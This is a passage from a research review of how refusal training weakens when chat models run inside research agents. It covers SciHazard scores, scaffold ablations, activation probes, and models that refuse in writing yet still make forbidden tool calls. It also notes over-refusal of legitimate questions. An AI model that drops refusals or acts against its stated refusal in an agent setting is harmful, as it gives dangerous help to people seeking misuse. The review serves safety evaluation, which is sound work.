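The formula has some debatable consequences. Because $E$ and $N$ start at 1, any answer that is not a refusal scores at least $H/4$. A useless answer to the most severe request therefore scores 1.25, which is higher than the score of 1 for a complete and novel answer to the mildest. StrongREJECT and DeepREJECT would both give the useless answer about zero. The minimum score also puts models at a disadvantage if they offer a safe alternative without using a recognised refusal phrase, because the program does not count such answers as refusals.

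Li and colleagues weight $E$ and $N$ equally because they say real harm requires both. But if both are necessary, averaging them is odd. Complete instructions that contain only common knowledge ($E = 4$, $N = 1$) get 62.5% of the maximum for their severity. Multiplying the two ratings and dividing by 16 would give 25%.

The same answer will score lower on net-new risk as public AI systems improve, because Li and colleagues compare it with what people can already get from textbooks, search engines and other AI systems. They excluded web pages published after 15 April 2026 and released their stored search results so that others can reproduce the scores.

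### Average harm and response-level harm

A system can have a low average harm score because it refuses often or because its answers contain little that is harmful. Suppose it receives $n$ requests and answers $m$ of them. Refusals score zero, so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_i \;=\; \frac{m}{n} \times \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{answered}} S_i$$

The first factor on the right is one minus the refusal rate. The second is the average score of the requests that the system answered, or response-level harm. In words:

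$$\text{average harm} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{response-level harm}$$

For example, the chat model o3 refused 82.2% of the harmful questions and had a response-level harm of 3.372. Multiplying that harm by the 17.8% of questions it answered gives 0.600, close to the published average of 0.597. GPT-5.4 refused only 18.8% but had a response-level harm of 1.783, for an average of 1.440. o3 is safer by average harm, but the answers it does give are more harmful, so anything that weakens its refusals could do more damage. Comparing response-level harm is not entirely fair, because the two models answered different subsets of the questions.

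The identity holds to within rounding for 30 of the 31 systems that Li and colleagues tested. The exception is Gemini Deep Research, whose published average is 1.856, while the other two figures imply 1.11. Using 1.11 would reduce the reported gap in average harm between deep research agents and ordinary chat models from 32.3% to about 25%.

A more general problem affects the absolute scores. Since $H$ cannot exceed 5, response-level harm cannot exceed $5(E + N)/8$, with $E$ and $N$ averaged over the same answers. For GPT-5.4, the published averages give a ceiling of 1.756, but the published score is 1.783. The same happens for 28 of the 31 systems. The questions were supposed to cover all five severity levels, but for these figures to be right, nearly all would need to have the highest severity. The columns may average over different sets of answers, or the calculation may differ from the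 printed formula. Until this is resolved, comparisons between systems are more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

### Do experts agree with the score?

Li and colleagues had PhD candidates rate answers to 173 harmful questions, with three annotators from the relevant field for each answer. Each annotator checked the facts, wrote out what somebody could do with the information, looked for obstacles and then rated the answer. This took an average of 1.47 hours per answer, which is too slow for rating thousands of reports.

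The annotators agreed much more closely on the components of harm than on harm as a whole. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.568 for a single overall harm rating, 0.811 for executability and 0.768 for net-new risk. Researchers often consider values below about 0.67 unreliable. Experts evidently differ in how they weigh a detailed but minor danger against a vague but serious one, a comparison that separate ratings don't require.

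Li and colleagues then compared automatic scores with the experts' scores using quadratic weighted kappa, another measure of agreement, which penalises large differences more than small ones. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, DeHarm reached 0.774, DeepREJECT 0.407 and StrongREJECT 0.283. This comparison favours DeHarm, because the experts' reference score combines their ratings using DeHarm's formula. The results for the separate components are more convincing. For executability, the checklist procedure with web search raised Gemini's agreement with the experts from 0.548, when it rated plans directly, to 0.764. For net-new risk, the full procedure raised agreement from 0.397 to 0.722. Web search improved agreement more for net-new risk, while splitting the task into smaller parts improved it more for executability.

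Another experiment altered the answers to 200 harmful questions in three ways. The first version gave wrong values for settings such as temperature, so the procedure would no longer work and a good measure should score it lower. The second added irrelevant pseudoscientific material, and the third added safety disclaimers. Neither addition should change the score, because the harmful content is still there. The table shows the average changes in score with Qwen3.5-35B as the judge.

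| Measure | Wrong settings (should fall) | Irrelevant material (should not change) | Disclaimers (should not change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeHarm | −26.9% | +1.4% | −0.8% |
| DeepREJECT | −28.9% | −26.4% | −13.2% |
| StrongREJECT | −39.6% | +11.9% | +5.5% |
| Judge rating overall harm | −1.6% | +17.4% | +5.1% |
| Judge rating scientific danger | −22.2% | +35.9% | +14.4% |

The judge that rated overall harm gave nearly the same score when the procedure stopped working, but a higher one when irrelevant jargon was added. Results also depend on the choice of judge. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, disclaimers cut the StrongREJECT score by 53.7%. A measure with this weakness would give a dangerous plan a lower harm score if the agent added an ethics paragraph. DeHarm did best on this test, though its designers also designed the test.

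The validation has other limits. PhD candidates know their fields but may lack the practical experience to spot why a procedure would fail. The severity levels were assigned by three language models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which were also among the systems tested. This overlap is probably a minor problem, because in a check of 360 questions, experts chose the same level as the models 91.4% of the time and were never more than one level away. Qwen3.5-35B judged all the main results and was also tested, both alone and as a backbone model.

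### From questions to research proposals

Most SciHazard items are specific questions from someone who appears to want something harmful, whereas an ideation agent usually receives an open goal. DeHarm fixes the severity, $H$, before the agent writes anything, so it cannot account for hazards that the agent introduces. A chemist's request for ways to recycle batteries would get $H = 1$, so even a plan to heat a flammable solvent on an open bench could score at most 1 out of 5. DeHarm also rates only how much an answer helps with misuse, so the lack of a fume hood would not raise the score, even though it makes the plan dangerous to a well-meaning reader.

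Other benchmarks for science have similar gaps. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) notes that existing tests concentrate on access to hazardous knowledge and on how well safeguards hold up. *SciTrace* (2026) adds safety checks to a research agent but still uses the 240 research tasks from Zhu and colleagues and their five-point safety score from GPT-4o. These tasks are closer to research goals, but single overall ratings from a model did badly in SciHazard's tests.

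Benchmarks for ideation agents mostly measure something other than harmfulness. *Ideation Arena* (2026) ranks systems by having experts compare the ideas they generate, and cautions against treating the ranking as a definitive measure of scientific creativity. The survey by Ding and colleagues lists benchmarks for idea quality separately from those for safety.

*Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published work to a safety score for research proposals. Three chat models wrote deliberately harmful proposals based on 51 papers about language technology. Each model then rated all the proposals from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, feasibility of misuse and technical soundness, and the overall score was the average. Because this procedure rates the proposal itself, it could in principle detect a hazard that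 was absent from the original goal.

The LLM judges were too inconsistent for automated scoring to work yet. GPT-4.1 gave the highest overall scores and Gemini 2.5 Pro the lowest, with Grok-3 in between. They agreed most on harmfulness and less on feasibility and soundness, which require expertise to judge. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that credible assessments need human evaluators. Their scoring also counts a section on risks and mitigations towards soundness, so adding one can raise a proposal's danger score. Because every proposal was harmful by design, the study cannot measure how often an ideation agent produces a dangerous plan from an ordinary goal, and no published benchmark appears to measure this.

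Some studies measure harmfulness without relying on a judge's opinion of a text. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) compares biological designs from AI agents with existing laboratory measurements, so nobody has to make anything dangerous to find out whether a design would work. This method excludes most new ideas, because nobody has measured them yet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured what people can do with a model's help and found that those with little training in biology could match or exceed experts on computer-based tasks. A similar study of an ideation agent would directly test whether its plans make people more capable of causing harm, but it would be far too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model.

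## Does refusal training carry over from the chat model to the research agent?

Researchers test this by sending the same harmful requests to a chat model and to an agent built on it, then comparing how often each refuses. If refusal training carried over completely, the two rates would be equal. In almost all of the comparisons below, the agent refuses less often, with drops ranging from a few percentage points to more than 80. The agents tested are deep research agents and simpler agents that can search or call a few tools, and none is a dedicated ideation agent.

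### The same questions with and without an agent

For seven deep research agents in their SciHazard tests, Li and colleagues also tested the backbone model, or a closely related model, on its own. One agent is o3 Deep Research, OpenAI's commercial agent, which runs a version of o3. The other six combine three backbone models with two open-source scaffolds, WebThinker and ByteDance's DeerFlow. Each table cell gives the chat model's figure first, then the agent's.

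| Backbone | Agent | Refusal rate | Response-level harm | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 Deep Research | 82.2% → 45.0% | 3.372 → 2.931 | 0.597 → 1.601 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | WebThinker | 53.7% → 12.1% | 2.895 → 2.869 | 1.331 → 2.520 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeerFlow | 53.7% → 25.8% | 2.895 → 2.191 | 1.331 → 1.625 |
| o3-mini | WebThinker | 73.2% → 41.7% | 2.694 → 2.384 | 0.723 → 1.391 |
| o3-mini | DeerFlow | 73.2% → 34.2% | 2.694 → 2.372 | 0.723 → 1.561 |
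| Qwen3.5-35B | WebThinker | 64.9% → 59.2% | 2.798 → 2.769 | 0.976 → 1.124 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | DeerFlow | 64.9% → 52.5% | 2.798 → 1.427 | 0.976 → 0.662 |

The refusal rate fell in all seven pairs, as did response-level harm, the average harm score of the answers that were not refusals. Average harm across all questions still rose in six pairs because the agents answered many more of them.

Since average harm is one minus the refusal rate, multiplied by response-level harm, the rise for o3 splits into two factors:

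$$\frac{1.601}{0.597} \;\approx\; \frac{1-0.450}{1-0.822} \times \frac{2.931}{3.372} \;\approx\; 3.09 \times 0.87$$

The agent answered about three times as many harmful questions as o3 did, but its answers were on average 13% less harmful. If it had kept o3's refusal rate, its average harm would have been about 0.52, slightly below o3's. The whole increase in average harm therefore comes from the agent refusing less often. This is even clearer for DeepSeek-R1 in WebThinker. Its answers were about as harmful as before, but the share of questions it answered rose from 46% to 88%, and average harm nearly doubled.

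The agent also answered many questions that o3 had refused, and if those answers were less severe, they would have lowered its average. Its answers to the questions that both answered were therefore not necessarily milder than o3's.

The rule for counting refusals may also exaggerate some of the drops in refusal rate, because a report that avoids the harmful part without using a stock refusal phrase counts as an answer. This could have affected the result for DeerFlow, whose answers scored much lower than those of its backbone models. It is unlikely to explain the result for DeepSeek-R1 in WebThinker, where the additional answers were about as harmful as the model's usual ones.

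The agents' percentages also appear to come from a smaller sample. For eight of the nine deep research agents in the study, the refusal rate matches a whole number of refusals out of 240, after rounding. That would be very unlikely if they had all received the full 2,400 questions. With 240 questions, the margin of error is about ±6 percentage points, so the 5.7-point drop for Qwen3.5-35B in WebThinker could be due to chance. The other six drops are too large for that.

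The pairs with open-source scaffolds, DeerFlow and WebThinker, are better evidence about the scaffold than the o3 pair because the researchers chose the backbone model themselves. OpenAI may have given the version of o3 in its agent further training or put different filters around it, so the o3 pair may differ in more than the scaffold.

### Fewer refusals of legitimate questions

The agents also refused fewer legitimate questions. SciHazard includes harmless questions that use alarming vocabulary, and o3 refused 16.8% of these when run without a scaffold, o3-mini 34.7% and DeepSeek-R1 54.7%. All three models answered every one of these questions when run as agents, in every scaffold they were tested in.

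As a chat model, DeepSeek-R1 refused half of the legitimate questions and a slightly smaller share of the harmful ones, so its refusals were a poor guide to intent. In DeerFlow, it refused about a quarter of the harmful questions and none of the legitimate ones. The agent was more dangerous on average, but its refusals were much better targeted. A developer who looked only at the harmful questions would miss that improvement, and might try to restore the chat model's refusal rate, which had also blocked legitimate work.

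Qwen3.5-35B in DeerFlow is the exception to both patterns. Its average harm fell from 0.976 to 0.662, and its refusal rate on legitimate questions rose from 16.8% to 88.3%. Li and colleagues call this combination anomalous and do not regard the low harm score as a sign of real safety.

Another reason it is a weak counterexample is that its refusal rate on harmful questions fell, as in the other pairs. Average harm fell because the answers were nearly useless, with a mean executability of 1.018 on a scale that starts at 1. The model and the scaffold most likely worked badly together, and a broken agent will look safe on any measure that scores unhelpful answers as less harmful.

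### The 32.3% headline

Li and colleagues calculated that average harm was 32.3% higher for nine deep research agents (1.504) than for 19 chat models (1.137). Correcting the inconsistent average for Gemini Deep Research, one of the nine agents, reduces the gap to about 25%.

A bigger problem is that the two groups contain different models. The chat group includes GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout, for example, which have no counterpart among the agents. Both refuse few harmful questions and have above-average harm scores, so they raise the chat models' mean and make the agents look better. When each of the seven agents in the table is compared with its own backbone model, average harm rises 57%, from 0.951 for the backbones to 1.498 for the agents. The headline figure therefore probably understates the effect for these backbones.

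However, the change in average harm varies too much across the seven pairs for a single percentage to describe it well, ranging from a 32% fall to a 168% rise. Which scaffold is used can matter more than whether the model runs as an agent or a chat model. With DeepSeek-R1, average harm rose by 0.29 from chat to DeerFlow and by another 0.90 from DeerFlow to WebThinker.

Li and colleagues also use Gemini Deep Research as evidence that agents can make the answers themselves more harmful. Its response-level harm is 29% higher than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they suggest that web search supplied hazardous knowledge the model lacked. This may happen, but the evidence is weak because it comes from the one row whose numbers are inconsistent, and Deep Research may not run on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Response-level harm did not rise in any of the pairs with a known backbone.

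### Plain requests to WebThinker and MiroFlow

The contrast is sharper in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, who used more openly harmful requests. They sent the 313 requests in the StrongREJECT test set, without disguising them, to seven open models, first alone and then as backbones of WebThinker. A judge model classified each response as a refusal or not, and every non-refusal counted as a success for the person asking.

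For QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, the success rate rose from 0% alone to 42% in WebThinker. The other six models had rates of 0% or 1% alone and between 10% and 63% in the agent. (Another table in the paper gives 7% as the judged rate for QwQ-32B alone. In the main results, 7% is the rate from counting refusal phrases, so this is probably a labelling error, and the rise is large either way.)

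The results also varied with the scaffold and the subject. In MiroFlow, another open-source agent, QwQ-32B's success rate on the same requests was only 16%. On medical requests from a different test set, its rate was 64% in WebThinker and 83% in MiroFlow, compared with 0% again for the model alone. Qwen3-32B, which had a rate of 20% in WebThinker on the general requests, reached only 5% on the medical ones. A developer therefore can't assume that the loss measured for one combination of model, scaffold and subject applies to another.

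GPT-5.4 kept far more of its refusals than QwQ-32B did. None of its direct answers counted as a success, compared with 10% of its answers in WebThinker. Its average DeepREJECT score rose by 18%, from 1.69 to 1.99, while QwQ-32B's rose from 0.01 to 2.31.

These figures fit a distinction that Li and colleagues draw between models that depend on refusing and models whose answers are less harmful. GPT-5.4 refused few SciHazard questions in chat, but its answers had the lowest response-level harm of any chat model. Such a model loses less safety when an agent weakens its refusals. This explanation is tentative because it rests on one model tested in one agent. GPT-5.4 is also the newest commercial backbone in any of these same-model comparisons, and OpenAI has since replaced it, so the results do not show how its successors behave.

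Chen and colleagues tested a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, in NemoClaw, an agent framework with built-in guardrails. The model refused all 60 sampled requests when it received them directly, but in the framework the average DeepREJECT score was 1.26. The guardrails mainly address operational risks such as data theft and were not designed to check whether a report is harmful.

Deliberate attacks on the agents generally raised success rates further, in some cases to nearly 100%.

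### Search is enough to lower refusal rates

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested much simpler agents than these. The agents could search for information and then answer, and they used either GPT-4o-mini or one of four open models with three to seven billion parameters.

On SafeArena, a set of harmful web tasks, the five models refused an average of 84% of requests without search, 63% with access to Wikipedia, and about 60% with access to the open web. On the harmful prompts from XSTest, another test set, the average refusal rate fell from 97% without search to 80% with Wikipedia, and two agents with web access averaged 78% and 83%. Most of the drop therefore came with access to Wikipedia, and access to the rest of the web made little further difference.

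Yu and colleagues also tested versions of the open models from which other developers had removed the internal mechanism for refusing. On SafeArena, one such version of Mistral-7B refused 46% of requests without search. The unmodified Mistral-7B refused 47% in one of the web agents. In this case, giving the model a search tool reduced refusals about as much as removing the refusal mechanism did.

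The drop in refusals overstates the increase in harm, because a model that stops refusing may still give a harmless or cautious answer. When Llama 3.2 gained web access, its refusal rate on XSTest fell from 98% to 88%, but its safety score went from 4.96 to 4.88 out of 5, a change within the margin of error. On SafeArena, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell from 75% to 57% in one web agent, and its safety score fell from 4.59 to 4.06.

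These models are small and old by current standards, but they are useful evidence because refusal rates fell in simple agents that had none of the elaborate planning in WebThinker or DeerFlow.

### Refusing in words and acting through tools

When an agent searches the literature or queries a database, the backbone model writes a tool call, a structured instruction that the scaffold carries out. A model can write a refusal and a tool call in the same response, and if the scaffold runs the call, the refusal does not prevent the action.

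Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) made the cleanest comparison between chat and tool use in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They gave eight open models harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a test set that includes the tools needed to carry out each task. Each model received the same tasks in two conditions. In one, it had no tools and answered in ordinary text, and in the other, it had the relevant tools and instructions to use them.

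All eight models refused less often with tools than in chat, by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points. Refusal rates in chat were a poor guide to refusal rates with tools. Gemma-4-12B and Llama-3.1-8B refused 93.5% and 94.1% of the tasks in chat, so an ordinary safety test would have rated them about the same. With tools, Gemma still refused 78.0% of the tasks, while Llama refused only 9.6%.

Part of the drop appeared as soon as the tools were visible, even when the instructions asked for an answer in prose. Rodríguez and colleagues had to score the two conditions differently, using a judge model for chat and checking for the relevant tool calls in the tool condition, and they acknowledge that this could account for some of the gap. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning where possible, so the figures may not apply to agents that reason at length before acting.

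Two papers from October 2026 looked more closely at what happens to individual refusals. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote matched versions of each request for chat and for tool use, and calculated

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

Across five open models, between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests a model refused in chat led to an unsafe call when it had tools. If refusals carried over completely, this share would be zero. Qwen3-14B had the highest share. It refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat, and about 150 of those led to an unsafe call when it had tools. Because the share counts only requests refused in chat, a low refusal rate does not by itself raise or lower it.

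Command R7B had the lowest value because it rarely used tools. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. A system prompt with explicit safety rules helped all five models, in some cases greatly. The share fell from 25% under a neutral prompt to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, and from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. One weakness of the comparison is that Gupta and colleagues changed the wording along with the tools, since only the tool versions of the requests named specific tools.

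The other October paper, *Before Retrieval Begins*, concerns the kind of tool that research agents use most. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven small open models a tool that fetches web pages, along with 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant page. In 33.6% of the resulting tool calls, the model refused the request in writing but still asked for the page.

Fetching a page does no harm in itself, so Nawal and colleagues also rated the final responses, whether or not the model had called the tool:

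$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{call})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{call}) + P(\text{no call})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no call})$$

Averaged over the seven models, 74.5% of responses after a call were harmful. The total must also include harmful responses without a call, because a model that rarely makes calls can still answer from what it already knows. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but all of its responses after a call were harmful, as were 64.5% of those without one. Its total is $0.078 \times 1 + 0.922 \times 0.645$, or about 67%.

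Safety training had some influence on the calls. The seven models fetched pages at least 95% of the time when asked to summarise them for a harmless purpose, and 8% to 90% of the time when harmful requests involved the same pages. Three commercial models fetched 93% to 99% of the pages for harmless requests and 21% to 44% for harmful ones. In a small pilot, further training on written refusals reduced harmful calls in some models.

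### Frontier models that refuse and act

The evidence on tool calls so far comes mostly from small open models. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six frontier models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in simulated workplaces such as a pharmaceutical company and a law firm. They counted the runs in which a model made a forbidden tool call and then refused the request in its final message. They did not compare chat with tool use.

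All six models at least occasionally refused in writing but also made a forbidden call. The rate was highest for GPT-5.2 under a system prompt that encouraged tool use, where it had made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs (79.3%) in which it refused in writing. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7.2%. When the system prompt instead told the models to verify authorisation before each call, the rates ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2.

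GPT-5.2's refusals still had some value. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the message that followed the last tool call, and counted it as a refusal only if it disclosed none of the private data they had planted. A model that queried a database, saw private records and then declined to pass them on would count as contradicting itself, even though its refusal prevented the disclosure. Five of the seven types of harmful scenario also used jailbreak techniques, so the rates do not describe plain requests.

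Under a neutral prompt, Claude made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models, but mostly because it made no tool call at all in 74% of runs. Among runs in which a model used at least one tool, the share without a forbidden call was only 11% to 24% across all six models. An agent that has to search to do its job would lose most of the protection that comes from not using tools.

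In research, whether a refusal after a tool call is still useful depends on what the tool does. In a self-driving laboratory, a call can start an experiment, and refusing afterwards is useless. An ideation agent mostly uses tools to read, and the danger is in the plan it writes. A late refusal can still prevent that harm if the scaffold stops there and does not pass the retrieved material to another agent that writes the plan.

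### The nearest tests to research ideation

Of the systems in the SciHazard study, InternAgent is the closest to an ideation agent. *InternAgent-1.5* (2026) describes one version as a framework for long-running scientific discovery that combines deep research, repeated refinement of proposed solutions and a long-term memory. That version works on both new algorithms and empirical science.

InternAgent refused none of the legitimate questions and only 8.3% of the harmful ones, fewer than any of the other 30 systems. Its average harm of 2.023 was the second highest, behind DeepSeek-R1 in WebThinker. Its response-level harm of 2.215 was fairly low, so the high average came from answering almost every question.

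The results don't show whether InternAgent's low refusal rate of 8.3% reflects a loss of refusals, because Li and colleagues do not name its backbone model. Llama 4 Scout refused only 12.5% on its own, so an agent built on a similar model could reach 8.3% with little loss. Intern-S1-Pro, a science model in the same group of systems, refused 68.0%. If InternAgent ran on that model, the drop would be larger than any in the table above. Even with a known backbone, the results would not show how InternAgent responds to a harmful research goal, because SciHazard consists of specific questions.

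A cybersecurity study comes closer to what an ideation agent produces, because one of its tests asks for a plan. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for coding agents. The targets were in fields the researchers think should always be off limits, such as healthcare and power grids. In some tasks, they told the agent to test realistic copies of websites from these fields for weaknesses. In others, they told it to examine a real site and write a plan for assessing its security, without attacking anything.

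GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the testing tasks but only 13% of the planning tasks. Six of the eight models refused at most 5% even of the testing tasks, so their refusal rates had little room to fall. Jones and colleagues attribute the low refusal rates for planning largely to the change in what they asked the models to do. They did not test the models in chat, and the two sets of tasks differed in other ways, so the result does not measure the scaffold's effect on refusal training. It does suggest that a model that often refuses to carry out a harmful task may still agree to plan it, which is all an ideation agent has to do.

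## Why does refusal weaken inside a research agent?

The scaffold that turns a chat model into a research agent gives the model a professional role, splits the user's request into smaller tasks, and fills the prompts with retrieved text. Researchers have proposed each of these changes as a reason for the drop in refusals. *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (2025), a component-by-component study of agents that operate websites, identifies similar factors: user goals written into the system prompt, actions generated over several steps, and the agent's ability to observe its environment.

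### An older explanation from chat models

*Jailbroken* (2023) proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work on chat models. The first is that developers train a model towards several objectives, such as following instructions and avoiding harm, which can conflict. The second is "mismatched generalization", where a model's general abilities work in almost any setting because it learned them from a vast range of text, but its safety training covers far fewer situations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates the second point and adds that safety training tends to overfit the patterns it contains. In an unfamiliar setting, a model may still be able to do a task that it hasn't learned to refuse there.

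Both reasons could apply to a research agent. The scaffold's prompts repeatedly instruct the model to complete a piece of research, and they look little like a harmful request typed into a chat window. But this explanation would fit almost any unfamiliar format and doesn't identify which part of an agent weakens refusal. Researchers have therefore looked for more specific evidence by examining the models' internals and testing the agent's parts separately.

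### What the probes found

Chen and colleagues trained two linear probes on QwQ-32B, the open reasoning model that lost many of its refusals in WebThinker. Such a probe, which classifies text from the model's activations $h$, places a flat boundary in the space of possible activations. The signed distance from that boundary is

$$d = \frac{w \cdot h + b}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and offset. Suppose there were only two activations, with $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -5$. A prompt that produced $h = (3, 1)$ would lie at $(9 + 4 - 5)/5 = 1.6$, on the refusal side. One that produced $h = (0, 0)$ would lie at $-1$, on the other side. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but the calculation is the same.

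The refusal probe was trained on 5,234 responses that a judge model labelled as refusals or non-refusals. It reads the last layer of QwQ-32B at the point where the model finishes its written reasoning and is about to answer. The harmfulness probe was trained on 8,797 examples of harmful and harmless text. On held-out examples, the refusal probe was right 89.19% of the time and the harmfulness probe 91.12%. Always guessing the more common label would be right roughly 52% and 57% of the time, respectively.

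When QwQ-32B received harmful questions directly, its activations clustered on the refusal side of the boundary. Adding a role description moved them slightly towards the boundary, and giving the model a task in that role moved them across it. In WebThinker, the harmfulness probe's readings were neutral for the Web Explorer's material and fluctuated near the boundary for the Research Assistant. They were consistently on the harmful side for the Writing Assistant, which turns the collected material into a report, but the refusal probe still showed no refusal.

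The refusal probe's result offers only a limited explanation of why refusal weakens, because the probe reads the activations just before the answer and so mostly confirms that the model is about to comply. Its training data also included 306 examples from StrongREJECT, the test set that Chen and colleagues used for the agent. Both probes were trained on ordinary chat text, so they may be less accurate on an agent's long prompts than the test figures suggest.

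Rodríguez and colleagues provide better evidence that models can register harm without refusing. They compared chat with tool use in eight open models and, for each model, found a direction in the activations that separated harmful from harmless requests in chat. When they used this direction to score requests for harm in the tool setting, a random harmful request scored above a random harmless one 76% to 91% of the time. The models still had the information they needed, but they applied a higher threshold for refusing. At the same harm score, they refused less often with tools than in chat, and the gap was widest for the requests with the lowest scores. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) similarly found that, over long conversations, harmfulness remained easier to detect in the activations than refusal.

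Mismatched generalization predicts roughly this pattern, in which a model's ability to recognise harm carries over to a new setting better than its tendency to refuse. However, Rodríguez and colleagues could not establish which stage of training produces the gap.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the direction found by their refusal probe affects behaviour. Intervening on it raised the share of harmful requests that WebThinker answered from 8% to 32%, with the prompt, role and retrieval unchanged. This supports a causal role for the direction, but the 8% baseline is puzzling because the same model in the same agent answered 42% of the same 313 requests in the main experiment. The set-ups must have differed in some way that the paper does not explain. When the researchers intervened at other points in the text, the rate stayed at 0% or 1%.

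A single direction in the activations is also unlikely to fully explain refusal in a model that reasons before it answers. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied a smaller reasoning model and found that its refusals depended on both its written reasoning and its activations.

### Roles

Chen and colleagues gave QwQ-32B harmful questions with and without a description of one of WebThinker's five roles. The attack success rate was 9.9% without a role and 13–22% with one. It rose to 51–76% when the model received tasks that the scaffold would assign to each role. The Writing Assistant role had the highest rate both with and without these tasks.

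The larger increase cannot be due to the role alone, because the wording of the request changed too. A task derived from a harmful question, such as editing a paragraph, may be harmless by itself, in which case the agent has no reason to refuse it.

Rodríguez and colleagues found even less effect from framing. Describing the model in its instructions as a tool-using agent, without giving it any tools, changed refusal rates by between −2 and +8 percentage points. Making tools visible, without telling the model to call them, lowered refusal rates by 6 to 39 points compared with chat.

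*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found a similar contrast in an experiment with robots. Models refused 73% of harmful requests from a user in text, and 84% when the text framed the request as a robot task. When the models controlled the robot, they refused only 18% to 25%. Giving them control therefore affected refusal much more than describing the request as a robot task did.

### Work split across steps

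Chen and colleagues also ran an ablation to see what each part of the system contributes. They started with QwQ-32B alone and added features of WebThinker until they had the full pipeline. The table gives the share of StrongREJECT requests that counted as answered and the average DeepREJECT score, which also reflects how useful the content is.

| Set-up | Requests answered | DeepREJECT (0 to 5) |
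|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B alone | 7% | 0.01 |
| With a role prompt | 16% | 1.70 |
| With a role prompt and web access | 19% | 1.99 |
| With a role prompt, web access and long examples | 23% | 1.96 |
| Full WebThinker pipeline | 42% | 2.31 |

The answer rate rose most, by 19 points, with the full pipeline, and Chen and colleagues conclude that multi-step execution weakens refusal independently of the other features. With 313 requests, the increases of three and four points for web access and long examples could easily be due to chance, but the increases for the role prompt and the full pipeline are too large for that.

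The 7% baseline is doubtful because it matches the count of refusal phrases in the main results, not the judge's rate of 0%. A baseline of 0% would raise the role prompt's contribution from 9 points to 16, nearly as large as the final step's.

The DeepREJECT scores suggest that the role prompt contributes even more, since it accounts for 1.69 of the total rise of 2.30. The average score of 1.70 with the role prompt also requires at least 34% of answers to contain some substance, although the judge counted only 16% as non-refusals. Many of these answers must therefore have counted as refusals under one measure and as partial help under the other. The ablation is good evidence that both roles and multi-step execution matter, but it cannot establish which matters more.

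Chen and colleagues suggest that splitting the work into steps lets harm build up without any single step looking harmful enough for the model to refuse. An experiment on simpler agents makes this plausible. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal and colleagues varied parts of harmful requests and measured how often a model fetched a web page. Wording the requested action neutrally changed the rate by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the level of detail. If a scaffold turns one request into several searches, the later prompts may contain the topic but not the action, although nobody appears to have tested this in a research agent.

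Splitting a task can also remove information by accident. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports 60,112 evaluations of six frontier models on tests of bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A scaffold that divided each question among several workers lowered the safety score by 7.3 points, mainly because it dropped the multiple-choice options from most workers' prompts. Two other scaffolds, one of them multi-agent, changed the average by less than a point. None of these tests measured compliance with harmful requests, so the results do not contradict the ablation, but they suggest that the effect of dividing a task depends on what the scaffold leaves out.

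Some scaffolds may give the model no way to refuse. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-5 initially refused no harmful tasks. After the researchers added a safety reasoning step and made refusal one of the available actions, both agents refused more than 90% of harmful tasks. Because the two changes were made together, the result does not show how much each contributed.

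### Retrieved text

When Chen and colleagues removed retrieval from the full WebThinker pipeline, the share of requests answered stayed about the same, but the DeepREJECT score fell from 2.31 to 1.71. They conclude that retrieval mainly makes the reports more detailed.

Other studies attribute more of the weakening to retrieved text. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which adds retrieved documents to the prompt. It found that a safe model could give unsafe answers even when the documents were safe.

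Yu and colleagues found that their search agents refused less than the same models without search. They then varied the amount and quality of retrieval with a small Llama model. Retrieving a single document noticeably lowered refusals. Retrieving ten documents in each of four rounds lowered them only slightly further, and more accurate searches made little difference. The researchers suggest that retrieved text may lead the model to treat the request as a summarising task, or that instructions to search and answer may override its safety training.

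Two studies from 2026 controlled the content of the documents. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, gave eight open models harmful requests and rated the answers from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The averages were:

| Condition | Average harm |
|---|---|
| No retrieved page | 1.80 |
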